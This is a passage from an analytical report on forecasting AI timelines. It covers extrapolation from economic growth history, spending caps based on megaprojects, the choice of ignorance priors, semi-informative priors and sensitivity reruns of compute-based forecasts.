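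## Past economic growth and past megaprojects as guides to growth and spending

Models of research and automation calculate growth from its causes. Forecasters can also extrapolate past output without modeling the causes. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and extending that trend predicts growth in the 21st century much like that in the 20th. World output has grown at a rising rate for about 12,000 years, and curves fitted to that record predict growth of more than 30% a year within decades. Davidson (2021) calls this "explosive growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

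### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes history as a series of periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. Its data cover two million years in 54 points. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the figures come from population estimates. Hanson combined three growth modes with the CES formula, which let the data determine how abruptly one gave way to the next.

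| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fit gives such a late date for industry because it places the present in the middle of a slow transition, with output still doubling only about every 15 years.

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson's third example is the speedup from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the growth of the hunting economy. If the next speedup resembles any of these three, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His dates for the next speedup range from 1976 to 2120.

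The range of doubling times is based on only two economic transitions and one biological one, so it is less precise than it looks. It also depends on the formula. A simple sum of four exponential terms fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

### Roodman's single curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one accelerating curve to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form:

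growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is gross world product, and s and δ are constants. The exponent B sets how the growth rate changes with the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate is steady on average. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes 68% as long as the last.

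World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the next doubling takes 13 years, the one after it 9, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 years and output becomes infinite in 2060. The median date in Roodman's model is 2047, which is earlier because the model treats recent growth as a temporary dip. According to Davidson, the model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, more than twice the actual trend.

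The random shocks turn the curve into a probability distribution, since an early plague or lucky invention can shift everything that follows. Even so, the chance in the fitted model that output never becomes infinite is only about 10^−69. Roodman doesn't believe this literally, because the economy would run into physical limits. He takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that output could collapse or rise enormously, most plausibly through AI.

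### The choice of window

Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter records and built a variant that starts from today's growth rate. Each time output grows by 60%, the variant takes a change in the growth rate that followed a similar increase in the past and applies it to the current rate.

| Record and method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Rich economies since 1900, constant trend | About 2% growth per person a year to 2100 |
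| World output since 1600 or 1800, Roodman's curve | Explosive growth eventually, but no better than even odds by 2100 |
| World output since 1300 or earlier, Roodman's curve | Better than even odds of explosive growth by 2100 |
| World output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's curve | Explosive growth in 2043, infinite output in 2047 |
| Same data, Davidson's variant | Explosive growth in 2082, or 2093 if older data count for less |
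| World population since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's curve | Infinite population in 2175 |
| World output since 2 million BC, Hanson's modes | Output doubling about every two weeks, probably starting by 2120 |

Single dates in the table are medians. Davidson's variant with discounted data gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

The forecasts based on recent data look more certain than they should. Some of these models assume that growth fluctuates around a constant average, and they put 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations away from their central forecast. But Davidson points out that such a model would find a constant average even in data that clearly accelerated. Expert opinion has a similar weakness. The organisers of one survey showed economists growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but none earlier, and every respondent thought it at least 90%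 likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100.

Economists also struggle to explain why growth should be steady. In most models that explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or fades. The steadiness itself is in dispute. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If so, productivity growth of 2% a year now would fall to 1% after 50 years, when productivity had doubled.

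### Unreliable ancient data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, calls most data on growth before modern times "extremely unreliable". He traced the economist Michael Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman used the same source as Kremer for population. For income per person, he assumed subsistence in 10,000 BCE and filled the gaps between a few estimates up to 1500 by letting income rise with population.

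Garfinkel concluded that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. In a reply, Paul Christiano agreed that if the population estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up between then and 1500 could disappear. He still preferred the continuous curve, because a model with separate growth modes has more parameters and fits the data after 1500 badly.

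Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering every figure according to its uncertainty, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the figures in the same direction, so it can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly. Davidson is right that errors in the ancient data hardly change the model's predictions but weaken the reasons to believe the model.

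Replying to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that the episodes may all be in the past. The economy grew faster in the 19th century, and has grown more slowly since 1960, than his own model predicts. He added that an episodic view does not guarantee a calm future, since Hanson's growth modes imply a more abrupt change than Roodman's curve does.

### The fall in fertility

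The usual explanation for acceleration is a feedback loop. New ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Kremer found some support for this in five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population 10,000 years earlier, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. Davidson notes that other differences could explain part of the match, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals for farming.

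From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to population and, tongue in cheek, predicted an infinite number of people on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy.

Davidson thinks the fall in fertility best explains why growth stopped accelerating, so he doesn't trust curves like Roodman's for an economy run by people. AI that could replace workers would restore the feedback loop, because an economy can build more machines when output rises. Davidson is unconvinced by the objection that 30% growth is unprecedented, since 0.3% growth was unprecedented in 1400 and 3% in 1900. He gives more weight to the lack of any sign of explosive growth in economic statistics and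 to the possibility that a few tasks that resist automation could limit growth (the weak-link problem).

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. This is the product of two probabilities: more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. An appendix puts the overall probability at about 30%. The growth record is evidence only about the second probability. For the first, Davidson relies on surveys of AI researchers, Cotra's forecast and a prior based on earlier attempts at ambitious technologies. Because the date of explosive growth depends on when the AI arrives, anyone who accepts the fertility argument can't take that date from economic history.

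### Spending limits from megaprojects

Cotra also drew on history when she capped spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's annual output. Epoch AI explains that she chose this limit after looking at megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. In her model, spending rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches the limit.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over several years, nearly 1% of what the United States produced in 1945. That figure covers the whole project, while Cotra's 1% limit applies to a single training run. If final runs use only a tenth of research compute, as in the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, a run costing 1% of national output would come with a research programme costing 10%, far more than the Manhattan Project. But an AI company can use sales of its last model to pay for the next run, and the Manhattan Project had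 no such revenue. The precedent therefore gives little reason to choose 1% rather than 0.3% or 3%.

Training runs in 2025 and 2026 were far below the limit. Cotra projected that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. At that price, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $1.25 billion, or 0.004% of US output of roughly $30 trillion. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed, would cost about $200 million at her 2026 price. Total investment in AI is much larger because it also covers experiments, chips that serve customers, and buildings that last for decades, so it can exceed 1% of output even if no single run comes close to that share.

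Spending seems to be growing faster than Cotra assumed. Effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year. Dividing this by the yearly gains in chip performance per dollar (1.49-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (about 3.2-fold) implies that spending has grown roughly 2.2-fold a year, compared with the 1.4-fold she assumed. At the faster rate, spending on the largest run would reach $300 billion, the current value of the limit, in about 2032 instead of 2041. Frontier AI companies' combined revenue in December 2025 was only a fifteenth of that.

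### What a tenfold change is worth

Suppose the requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, Cotra's medium-horizon median, and US output stays at $30 trillion. If algorithms had improved fourfold by 2025, as she assumed, Grok 4's training run is equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The requirement is 7.2 orders of magnitude larger. Under her assumptions, affordable compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year while spending is rising, and by 0.24 a year once only chips and algorithms improve.

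| Limit on one run | Spending reaches the limit | Requirement becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of output, $30 billion | 2034 | 2049 |
| 1%, $300 billion | 2041 | 2045 |
| 10%, $3 trillion | Not before the requirement is met | 2043 |

Lowering the spending limit tenfold adds about four years to the forecast, while raising it tenfold removes less than two, because developers can afford the training run before they reach the higher limit. For a much larger requirement, a tenfold change shifts the forecast by about four years in either direction (1/0.24). With the recent growth rates for chips and algorithms, which add up to 0.67 orders of magnitude a year, the shift would be only a year and a half. The limit has no effect on a forecast if developers meet the requirement before their spending reaches the limit.

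Davidson's 2023 takeoff model allows a larger maximum than Cotra's, which is one reason its median date is ten years earlier. In its simplest version, growth also slows when spending runs into a constraint. Effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips they devote to one training run.

### Input or check

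Hanson's and Roodman's forecasts take both the date and the speed of future growth from the historical record and could not be made without it. The same is true of Davidson's variant and of conventional projections of 2% a year.

Cotra's date is based on compute. In a 2021 report, Davidson checked that date against the growth record and found no strong reason in economic history to rule out a transformation this century. This is a weak test, since a wide range of dates would have passed it. Growth directly affects Cotra's calculation only through the spending limit, which rises with national output. If the US economy grew by 2.5% a year for 20 years, the limit would rise by a factor of 1.6, which would bring the date forward by less than a year.

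Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* calculate economic growth as a result. A user could compare that growth with Roodman's curve, but agreement would only weakly confirm the models, because all three contain a loop in which economic output funds the inputs that raise output further. Kwa's two-equation model doesn't include an economy, so neither the growth record nor a spending limit based on national output directly affects the date it forecasts.

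## Choosing a prior that expresses ignorance

A forecaster who removes a number taken from brains, evolution or economic history usually replaces it with an ignorance prior, a probability distribution meant to favour no value of the unknown quantity over another. This is easy for a die because nothing distinguishes one face from another, so each gets a probability of one sixth. John Maynard Keynes named this reasoning the principle of indifference. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, states it without mentioning probability: if we have no grounds for preferring one outcome over another, we should believe in each equally.

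### One unknown, several descriptions

The principle gives contradictory answers when there is more than one way to describe the unknown, a problem known as Bertrand's paradox. In Joseph Bertrand's simplest example, someone picks a number between 0 and 100. If we are indifferent about the number, the chance that it is below 50 is 1/2. The number is below 50 exactly when its square is below 2,500, but if we are indifferent about the square, which lies between 0 and 10,000, the chance is 1/4. Norton also describes a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that a cube's side is shorter than 1 cm is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether we are indifferent about its length, its surface area or its volume.

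The same problem arises with a compute requirement. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement lies between 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest known training run, and 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation in animal evolution. This example ignores improvements in algorithms. The table gives the chance that the requirement is below 10^32 FLOP.

| Equal probability for equal steps in | Chance below 10^32 FLOP | Median requirement |
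|---|---|---|
| FLOP | About one in a billion | 5 × 10^40 |
| Model size | About one in 32,000 | 2.5 × 10^40 |
| Logarithm of FLOP | 36% | 10^34 |
| Capability per FLOP | 99.999% | 2 × 10^27 |

Five of the range's 14 orders of magnitude lie below 10^32 FLOP, which gives the 36%. In plain FLOP, everything below 10^32 makes up only a billionth of the range. Capability per FLOP is the inverse of the requirement, so it runs from 10^−41 to 10^−27, and requirements below 10^32 take up nearly all of that range. The row for model size assumes that training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, as in the Chinchilla scaling law.

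Hardly anyone would defend the extreme rows. Equal probability per FLOP puts 90% of the total between 10^40 and 10^41, and equal probability per unit of capability per FLOP puts 90% between 10^27 and 10^28. But both apply the principle correctly, so rejecting them requires some other reason.

Norton uses a puzzle by Richard von Mises to argue that a problem may have no single right description. A glass holds wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. If we are indifferent about the first ratio, the chance that the glass holds more wine than water is one third, but if we are indifferent about the second, it is two thirds. The two descriptions are identical except that "wine" and "water" have changed places, so neither can have a feature that makes it the right one. A distribution that treats both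 ratios alike can't be uniform in either. The most familiar such distribution is the log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/x, and it gives the sensible answer of one half. Infinitely many other distributions also satisfy the symmetry.

### The case for the log-uniform prior

The log-uniform prior gives the same answer under many descriptions of the problem. Some charts measure training compute in petaflop-days, which are about 10^20 FLOP each. In those units the range runs from 10^7 to 10^21 and the threshold is 10^12, so the chance is still 5/14, or about 36%. Converting to a variable related to compute by a power law doesn't change the answer either. If the forecaster spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude of model size, the range covers 7 orders, 2.5 of them below the threshold, which again gives 36%. The same is true for capability per FLOP.

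The physicist Edwin Jaynes used the point about units to argue that two people who know nothing about a time constant should have the same prior, even if one measures in minutes and the other in seconds. Only a density proportional to 1/t allows this. Norton objects that the two people are not in quite the same position, because both know that one of them will read a number 60 times as large as the other's. He concedes that this difference may be too small to matter, but the argument is less secure than the one about wine and water.

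Forecasters of AI have a better reason to use orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows multiplicatively, and if the growth rate is steady, each order of magnitude takes equally long to cross. A log-uniform prior over the compute requirement then gives every year the same probability. This is a good reason, but it relies on knowledge of how AI develops, so a forecaster who chooses the logarithmic scale because of it is no longer expressing ignorance.

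The prior also needs bounds. Without them, the density has an infinite total and every order of magnitude has probability zero. The lower bound in the example is measured, since it is the size of the largest training runs so far, which have not been enough. The upper bound comes from evolution. Raising it from 10^41 to 10^50 FLOP lowers the chance that the requirement is below 10^32 from 36% to 22%. Raising it to 10^60, the estimate for simulating evolution atom by atom, lowers the chance to 15%. A forecaster who replaces Cotra's brain estimates with a log-uniform prior may therefore still be relying on her evolution estimate, which depends on her count of nematodes.

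Ignorance about the parts of a calculation is different from ignorance about the result. Suppose the requirement is the product of two unknown factors, such as the computation per data point and the number of data points, and each has a log-uniform prior over seven orders of magnitude. Their product still covers 14 orders, but values near the middle are more probable because more combinations produce them. The chance of a requirement below 10^32 is 26%, compared with 36% under a log-uniform prior on the requirement itself. Splitting the calculation into more factors therefore makes the forecast look more confident without adding any information.

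No formula can avoid these problems altogether. Suppose we know only that x, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, lies between 0 and 1. We could just as well describe it by the fraction AI can't do, 1 − x. If we are equally ignorant of both, x must be as likely to fall below 0.2 as above 0.8. Norton shows that many other ways of relabeling such a quantity also return the original when applied twice. One of them is 1 − √(2x − x²), which turns 0.2 into 0.4. By the same reasoning, x must be as likely to fall below 0.2 as above 0.4. Together, the two requirements give zero probability to values between 0.4 and 0.8, and similar steps rule out every other value.

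Norton concludes that no probability distribution expresses complete ignorance. A completely ignorant person would give the same degree of belief to every claim that could be either true or false, so "below 10^32" and "below 10^28" would be equally credible. Such degrees of belief don't add up like probabilities, and nobody can calculate a median date from them. Forecasters can rightly reply that they are never completely ignorant, but then they have to say what they know, and that knowledge enters the prior through the choice of scale and bounds.

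### Should every order of magnitude count equally?

Two commenters argued about this under Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. One said the estimate for evolution was irrelevant to Cotra's argument, because nothing would change if it were 10^60 operations instead of 10^43, the figure in Yudkowsky's essay. The other answered that if the ceiling were 40 orders of magnitude away instead of 20, the probability for a typical order of magnitude would fall from 5% to 2.5%. This commenter also endorsed the general rule that if we know only that something is possible with 10^43 FLOP and impossible with 10^23, we should give it a 50% chance of being possible with 10^33.

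The critic found this very implausible. A proof that interstellar travel is possible with fuel that holds Y times as much energy as current fuel wouldn't justify a 50% chance that √Y times is enough. The critic added that brute-force evolution would be hopeless with only four more orders of magnitude of compute than developers had, and that the upper bound from evolution is irrelevant to neural networks, which might succeed at that scale. The defender replied that reductions such as 10^40 to 10^30 seem routine for ordinary algorithms, and that the running time of one algorithm is often a useful guide to that of a very different one. The defender considered a 20% chance for the next four orders of magnitude a fine first estimate, but thought forecasters should go on to refine it.

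The defender is right that the ceiling matters, since a method known to work limits the requirement even if developers end up using another. But the critic is right that the log-uniform prior behaves strangely when the ceiling changes. If biologists discovered that evolution had used 10^50 FLOP, we would learn nothing about language models, yet the probability of a requirement below 10^32 would fall by more than a third. That change makes sense only for someone whose evidence consists of little more than the two bounds.

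The defender also departed from equal weights during the exchange, remarking that an unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31. Under a log-uniform prior the two ranges are equally probable, since both cover five orders of magnitude. The remark amounts to applying the log-uniform prior to the exponent instead of the number. In the example, this raises the chance of a requirement below 10^32 from 36% to 41%. However, the same method gives 49% if the forecaster measures in petaflop-days, so it loses the log-uniform prior's main advantage, which is that the result doesn't depend on the unit.

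In *Fun with +12 OOMs (orders of magnitude) of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) argued for unequal weights by asking what developers could build if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. Projects that used 10^23 FLOP by 2020 could then have used 10^35. One imagined project trains a game-playing AI the size of a human brain on 30,000 computer games and the internet. In another, a language model with 10^17 parameters breaks tasks into parts and passes them to copies of itself. Kokotajlo put the chance that such projects would produce transformative AI within five years at 90%, compared with about 50% in Cotra's distribution. Raising Cotra's figure to 80% would move her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

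A log-uniform prior from 10^23 to 10^41 FLOP puts 67% of the probability below 10^35, which is 12 of the 18 orders of magnitude into the range. If the range ends at 10^41, Kokotajlo's 90% averages 7.5% for each of the first 12 orders of magnitude and 1.7% for each of the last six. One reviewer objected that the examples gave the projects' compute use but very few details of what they would achieve. Kokotajlo agreed that the post had left readers to work this out, and later lowered the estimate to 80% after discussing it with people who were less confident.

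The thought experiment improves on indifference because it uses knowledge of real training methods, but it still contains analogies. Besides the brain-sized game player, the five projects include a search for working minds among simulated human brains and a simulation of evolution that would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra estimates evolution was.

### The same problem for returns to research

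If Jones's law holds and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, software progress accelerates after full automation when β, the difficulty exponent, is below 1. Suppose a forecaster knows only that β is between 0.3 and 3. The chance of acceleration is then:

- uniform in β: (1 − 0.3) / (3 − 0.3) = 26%
- uniform in the logarithm of β: log(1/0.3) / log(3/0.3) = 52%
- uniform in 1/β: (1/0.3 − 1) / (1/0.3 − 1/3) = 78%

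None of the answers here is absurd, so the choice is harder than it was for the compute requirement. Under these assumptions, the returns to research, r, equal 1/β, and researchers use both quantities. Two people who know equally little could disagree by a factor of three because they learned the law from papers that use different quantities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a general argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler. Someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should treat equal intervals alike, and should also suspend judgement about any other quantity that describes the same thing. But no single prior can treat equal intervals alike for both X and 1/X. The article gives an example from climate science, where one modeller might use the speed at which ice falls through clouds and another the time it stays in them.

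The log-uniform prior is a reasonable compromise because it treats β and 1/β alike. The argument from units does not support it here, since β is a pure number. Its result also depends on where the modeller sets the bounds relative to the threshold of 1. If β ranges from 1/3 to 3, the chance that it exceeds 1 is exactly 50%, because 1 is the midpoint of the range on a log scale. With Forethought's bounds for r, 0.4 and 3.6, the chance that r exceeds 1 is roughly 60% under a log-uniform prior, 81% under a prior uniform in r, and about a third under one uniform in 1/r.

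### Semi-informative priors

Another approach uses how long people have already been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than compute requirements. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, and who knows only how much effort has gone into AI research each year and that no one has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

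The starting point is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a trial, there were 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of success within 16 years, by 2036, was:

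1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%

Davidson considers this much too high, because the rule also implies a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in their first year and a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. This is Bertrand's paradox again, since a uniform prior for the yearly chance is not uniform for the monthly chance. The forecast for 2036 hardly changes with the length of a trial (monthly trials also give 20%), because by then the long record of failure outweighs the prior.

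Davidson therefore replaced the fixed 50% with an adjustable first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial becomes:

1 / (N + n/v)

The number v controls how quickly failures lower the chance, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. The other two inputs are the date when serious efforts began and the definition of a trial. With N = 300, the chance for the next year was 1/300 in 1956 and 1/364 after 64 failures. The decline is small, so decades without AGI are weak evidence that it is far away. In this framework, putting the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% requires having believed from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

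Davidson also counted trials as percentage increases in total researcher-years and in the compute used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so many trials would take place before 2036.

| Trials based on | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with efforts starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
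| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three types of trial, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036. Davidson chose the weights by intuition.

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input, and it comes from technologies other than AI. Davidson looked at four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. Davidson listed 11 examples of the first class, with a median completion time of 75 years. A first-trial probability of 1/76 would give a 50% chance of success within 75 years, and about 10% by 2036 instead of 4%. But the list contains completed projects, so it probably makes success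 look too quick. Davidson settled on 1/300, with a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak. The alternative starting date of 2000 also rests on an analogy, because it is roughly when researchers could first afford as much computation as a human brain performs.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the framework, called it "useless" because there was no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because each choice of inputs amounts to a probability distribution for the total effort AGI will take, which one can judge directly. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simpler model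 to within a factor of two.

A more serious weakness is that the framework ignores how capable AI has become. With yearly trials and N = 300, everything that happened from 2021 to 2026 counts as six more failures, which lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to update with other evidence, and by now that evidence matters far more than the prior.

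Each failure also makes success on the next trial less likely in Davidson's framework, whereas it makes success more likely under a log-uniform prior. In the compute example, the log-uniform prior initially gives each order of magnitude a probability of 1/14, or 7%. If developers reach 10^34 FLOP without success, seven orders remain, and the chance for the next one rises to 14%. Davidson's framework behaves differently because it has no point by which AGI must have arrived. Whether failure should make a forecaster more hopeful about the next attempt therefore depends on whether they trust the upper bound.

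### Using several priors at once

If no single distribution expresses ignorance, a forecaster can use a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. Each member updates on new evidence in the usual way, and the forecaster reports the lowest and highest probabilities. For the research exponent, the three priors give a 26% to 78% chance of acceleration. Reporting a range also distinguishes situations that can look the same when only one probability is given. A coin that has landed heads in half of a hundred tosses has a probability of heads of about 50%, while for a coin of unknown bias the range could be 0 to 100%.

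A committee that includes every possible prior can never learn anything, because its opinions always range from 0 to 100%. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if the compute requirement is below 10^32 FLOP as it is otherwise. A member who gave a requirement that low a 1% chance now gives it 9%, and one who gave it 99% now gives it 99.9%. But members who started at exactly 0% or 100% don't move, and others still fill the range between them. To learn from evidence, the forecaster has to exclude extreme opinions at the start, which again takes judgement.

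New evidence can even widen the range of probabilities. Suppose someone writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and covers the markings that show which side is heads. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. If the coin lands with the claim face up, it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. An observer who expresses ignorance about the claim as a wide range of probabilities then has to give heads that same range.

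Using a range of probabilities also makes decisions harder. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. If the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet could be anything from −$10 to $15. Someone considering each bet separately may therefore find no reason to accept either, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Some decision rules avoid this mistake, but philosophers disagree about whether those rules work well in other cases.

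A forecaster can apply a set of priors by publishing the list and only those conclusions that every prior in it supports. Karnofsky similarly gives ranges of probabilities he considers defensible. For transformative AI by 2060, his own estimate was 50% and his range was 25% to 75%. For transformative AI by 2036, he had little sympathy for probabilities below 10% or above 50%. These ranges draw heavily on Cotra's report, so they still depend on analogies to brains and evolution.

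For the stylised compute requirement, a set could contain log-uniform priors that start at 10^27 FLOP and end anywhere from 10^41 to 10^50. All of them put the chance of a requirement below 10^32 between 22% and 36%. This chance is not very sensitive to the ceiling, which would have to be 10^127 FLOP to bring it down to 5%. But this holds only for log-uniform priors, and adding the prior that is uniform in FLOP would lower the bottom of the range to one in a billion.

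Whether a wide range is useful depends on the decision. A government that would prepare for accelerating software progress at any probability above 10% can act on a range of 26% to 78% without choosing among the priors. An investor who needs to know whether acceleration is more likely than not has to choose a prior.

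## Rerunning the models without the borrowed inputs

An audit shows which inputs a modeller borrowed. To learn how much a forecast depends on them, the modeller has to run it again with other values. The results are easiest to interpret if the replacements follow a fixed order:

1. Replace one borrowed input with an ignorance prior and leave the rest alone.
2. Replace all the inputs that share a source, because an error in the source would change them together.
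3. Replace everything borrowed, including the bounds of the ignorance priors.

After each run, the modeller compares the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the order of events. The median alone isn't enough, because replacing a borrowed input can leave it almost unchanged while making a very early date four times as likely.

### A forecast with three inputs

The following example is simple enough to calculate by hand. It has a compute requirement, a growth rate for effective compute, and a gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. AI doesn't speed up research in this example, so:

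years to full automation = orders of magnitude to the requirement / growth per year

years from 20% to full automation = gap in orders of magnitude / growth per year

The requirement comes from Cotra's brain-based estimates. If algorithms have improved 3.2-fold a year since 2020, they are now about 1,000 times as efficient, so a run of Grok 4's size with today's algorithms is equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in her units. The medians of her three neural-network hypotheses are 2.3, 4.8 and 7.3 orders of magnitude above that, so the borrowed version treats every distance from 2 to 8 orders of magnitude as equally likely. The gap can be anything from 1 to 7 orders of magnitude, centred on Davidson's 4. Growth is a measured input, currently about one order of magnitude a year, and the example allows 0.5 to 1.5.

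The ignorance prior for the requirement is log-uniform from today's largest run to one of the two ceilings based on evolution, 10^41 or 10^47 FLOP, which are about 11 and 17 orders of magnitude away. For the gap, the prior makes the 20% level equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between today's compute and the full requirement.

| Version | Years to full automation (10th, 50th, 90th percentile) | Years from 20% to full (10th, 50th, 90th percentile) | Runs in which AI has already passed 20% |
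|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs borrowed | 2.5, 5.0, 9.3 | 1.6, 4.0, 7.9 | 35% |
| Gap replaced | 2.5, 5.0, 9.3 | 0.4, 2.2, 5.7 | 0% |
| Requirement replaced, ceiling 10^41 | 1.1, 5.5, 11.8 | 1.6, 4.0, 7.9 | 36% |
| Both replaced, ceiling 10^41 | 1.1, 5.5, 11.8 | 0.2, 2.1, 7.1 | 0% |
| Both replaced, ceiling 10^47 | 1.7, 8.5, 18.2 | 0.4, 3.3, 11.0 | 0% |
| Both borrowed, growth fixed at 0.4 | 6.5, 12.5, 18.5 | 4.0, 10.0, 16.0 | 35% |

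With the lower ceiling, replacing the requirement adds only half a year to the median, but the 10th percentile falls by more than half. The brain estimates had ruled out AI needing less than 100 times today's effective compute, and the ignorance prior allows it.

Replacing the gap cuts the median takeoff from 4.0 years to 2.2 and raises the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from 2% to 23%. The 2% resulted mostly from the borrowed range, which started at one order of magnitude. The date of full automation doesn't change, because AI doesn't help with research here.

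The last column gives the share of runs that imply AI can already do 20% of cognitive tasks. This happens in about a third of the runs with a borrowed gap, because the gap is larger than the distance to the requirement. A modeller who rejects that implication has to discard those runs, as Davidson did, and this makes the gap and the requirement dependent on each other even if the modeller drew them separately. The share is 0% in the other rows because the ignorance prior assumes that the 20% level is still ahead of us.

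Raising the ceiling from 10^41 to 10^47 adds three years to the median, more than replacing the brain estimates did. The ceiling is also a biological estimate, and if it is also removed, the model gives no date. The measured growth rate then implies only that each additional order of magnitude in the requirement delays full automation by eight months to two years.

The growth rate affects the median more than either borrowed input does. Changing it to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Cotra projected in 2020, moves the median from 5.0 years to 12.5 (last row). A modeller who checks only the analogies can therefore miss the largest source of error.

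### Where Kwa's forecast is sensitive

Kwa's two-equation model has a median of 2032 for AI that can do 99% of AI research. The sensitivity analysis that METR published with it changes one parameter at a time and draws the others from their usual ranges. Setting β, the rising difficulty of research, to 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 delays the median only to 2034. The slowness of automation, 1/v, has to exceed 3.6 to delay the median to 2036. At that value, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Dates after 2036 therefore require unfavourable values for both parameters. Labour's share of research has little effect because labour and compute both grow quickly.

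Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. The conclusion is sound within the ranges that Kwa chose, but the range for 1/v is a guess. If automation starts at 37.5% and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, each unit of 1/v adds about two years to the wait for 99% automation. Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2 gives 3 to 8 years. Halving the lower end and doubling the upper end gives 1.5 to 17 years, which extends into the 2040s. (This calculation leaves out feedback, rising difficulty and slower growth in compute.)

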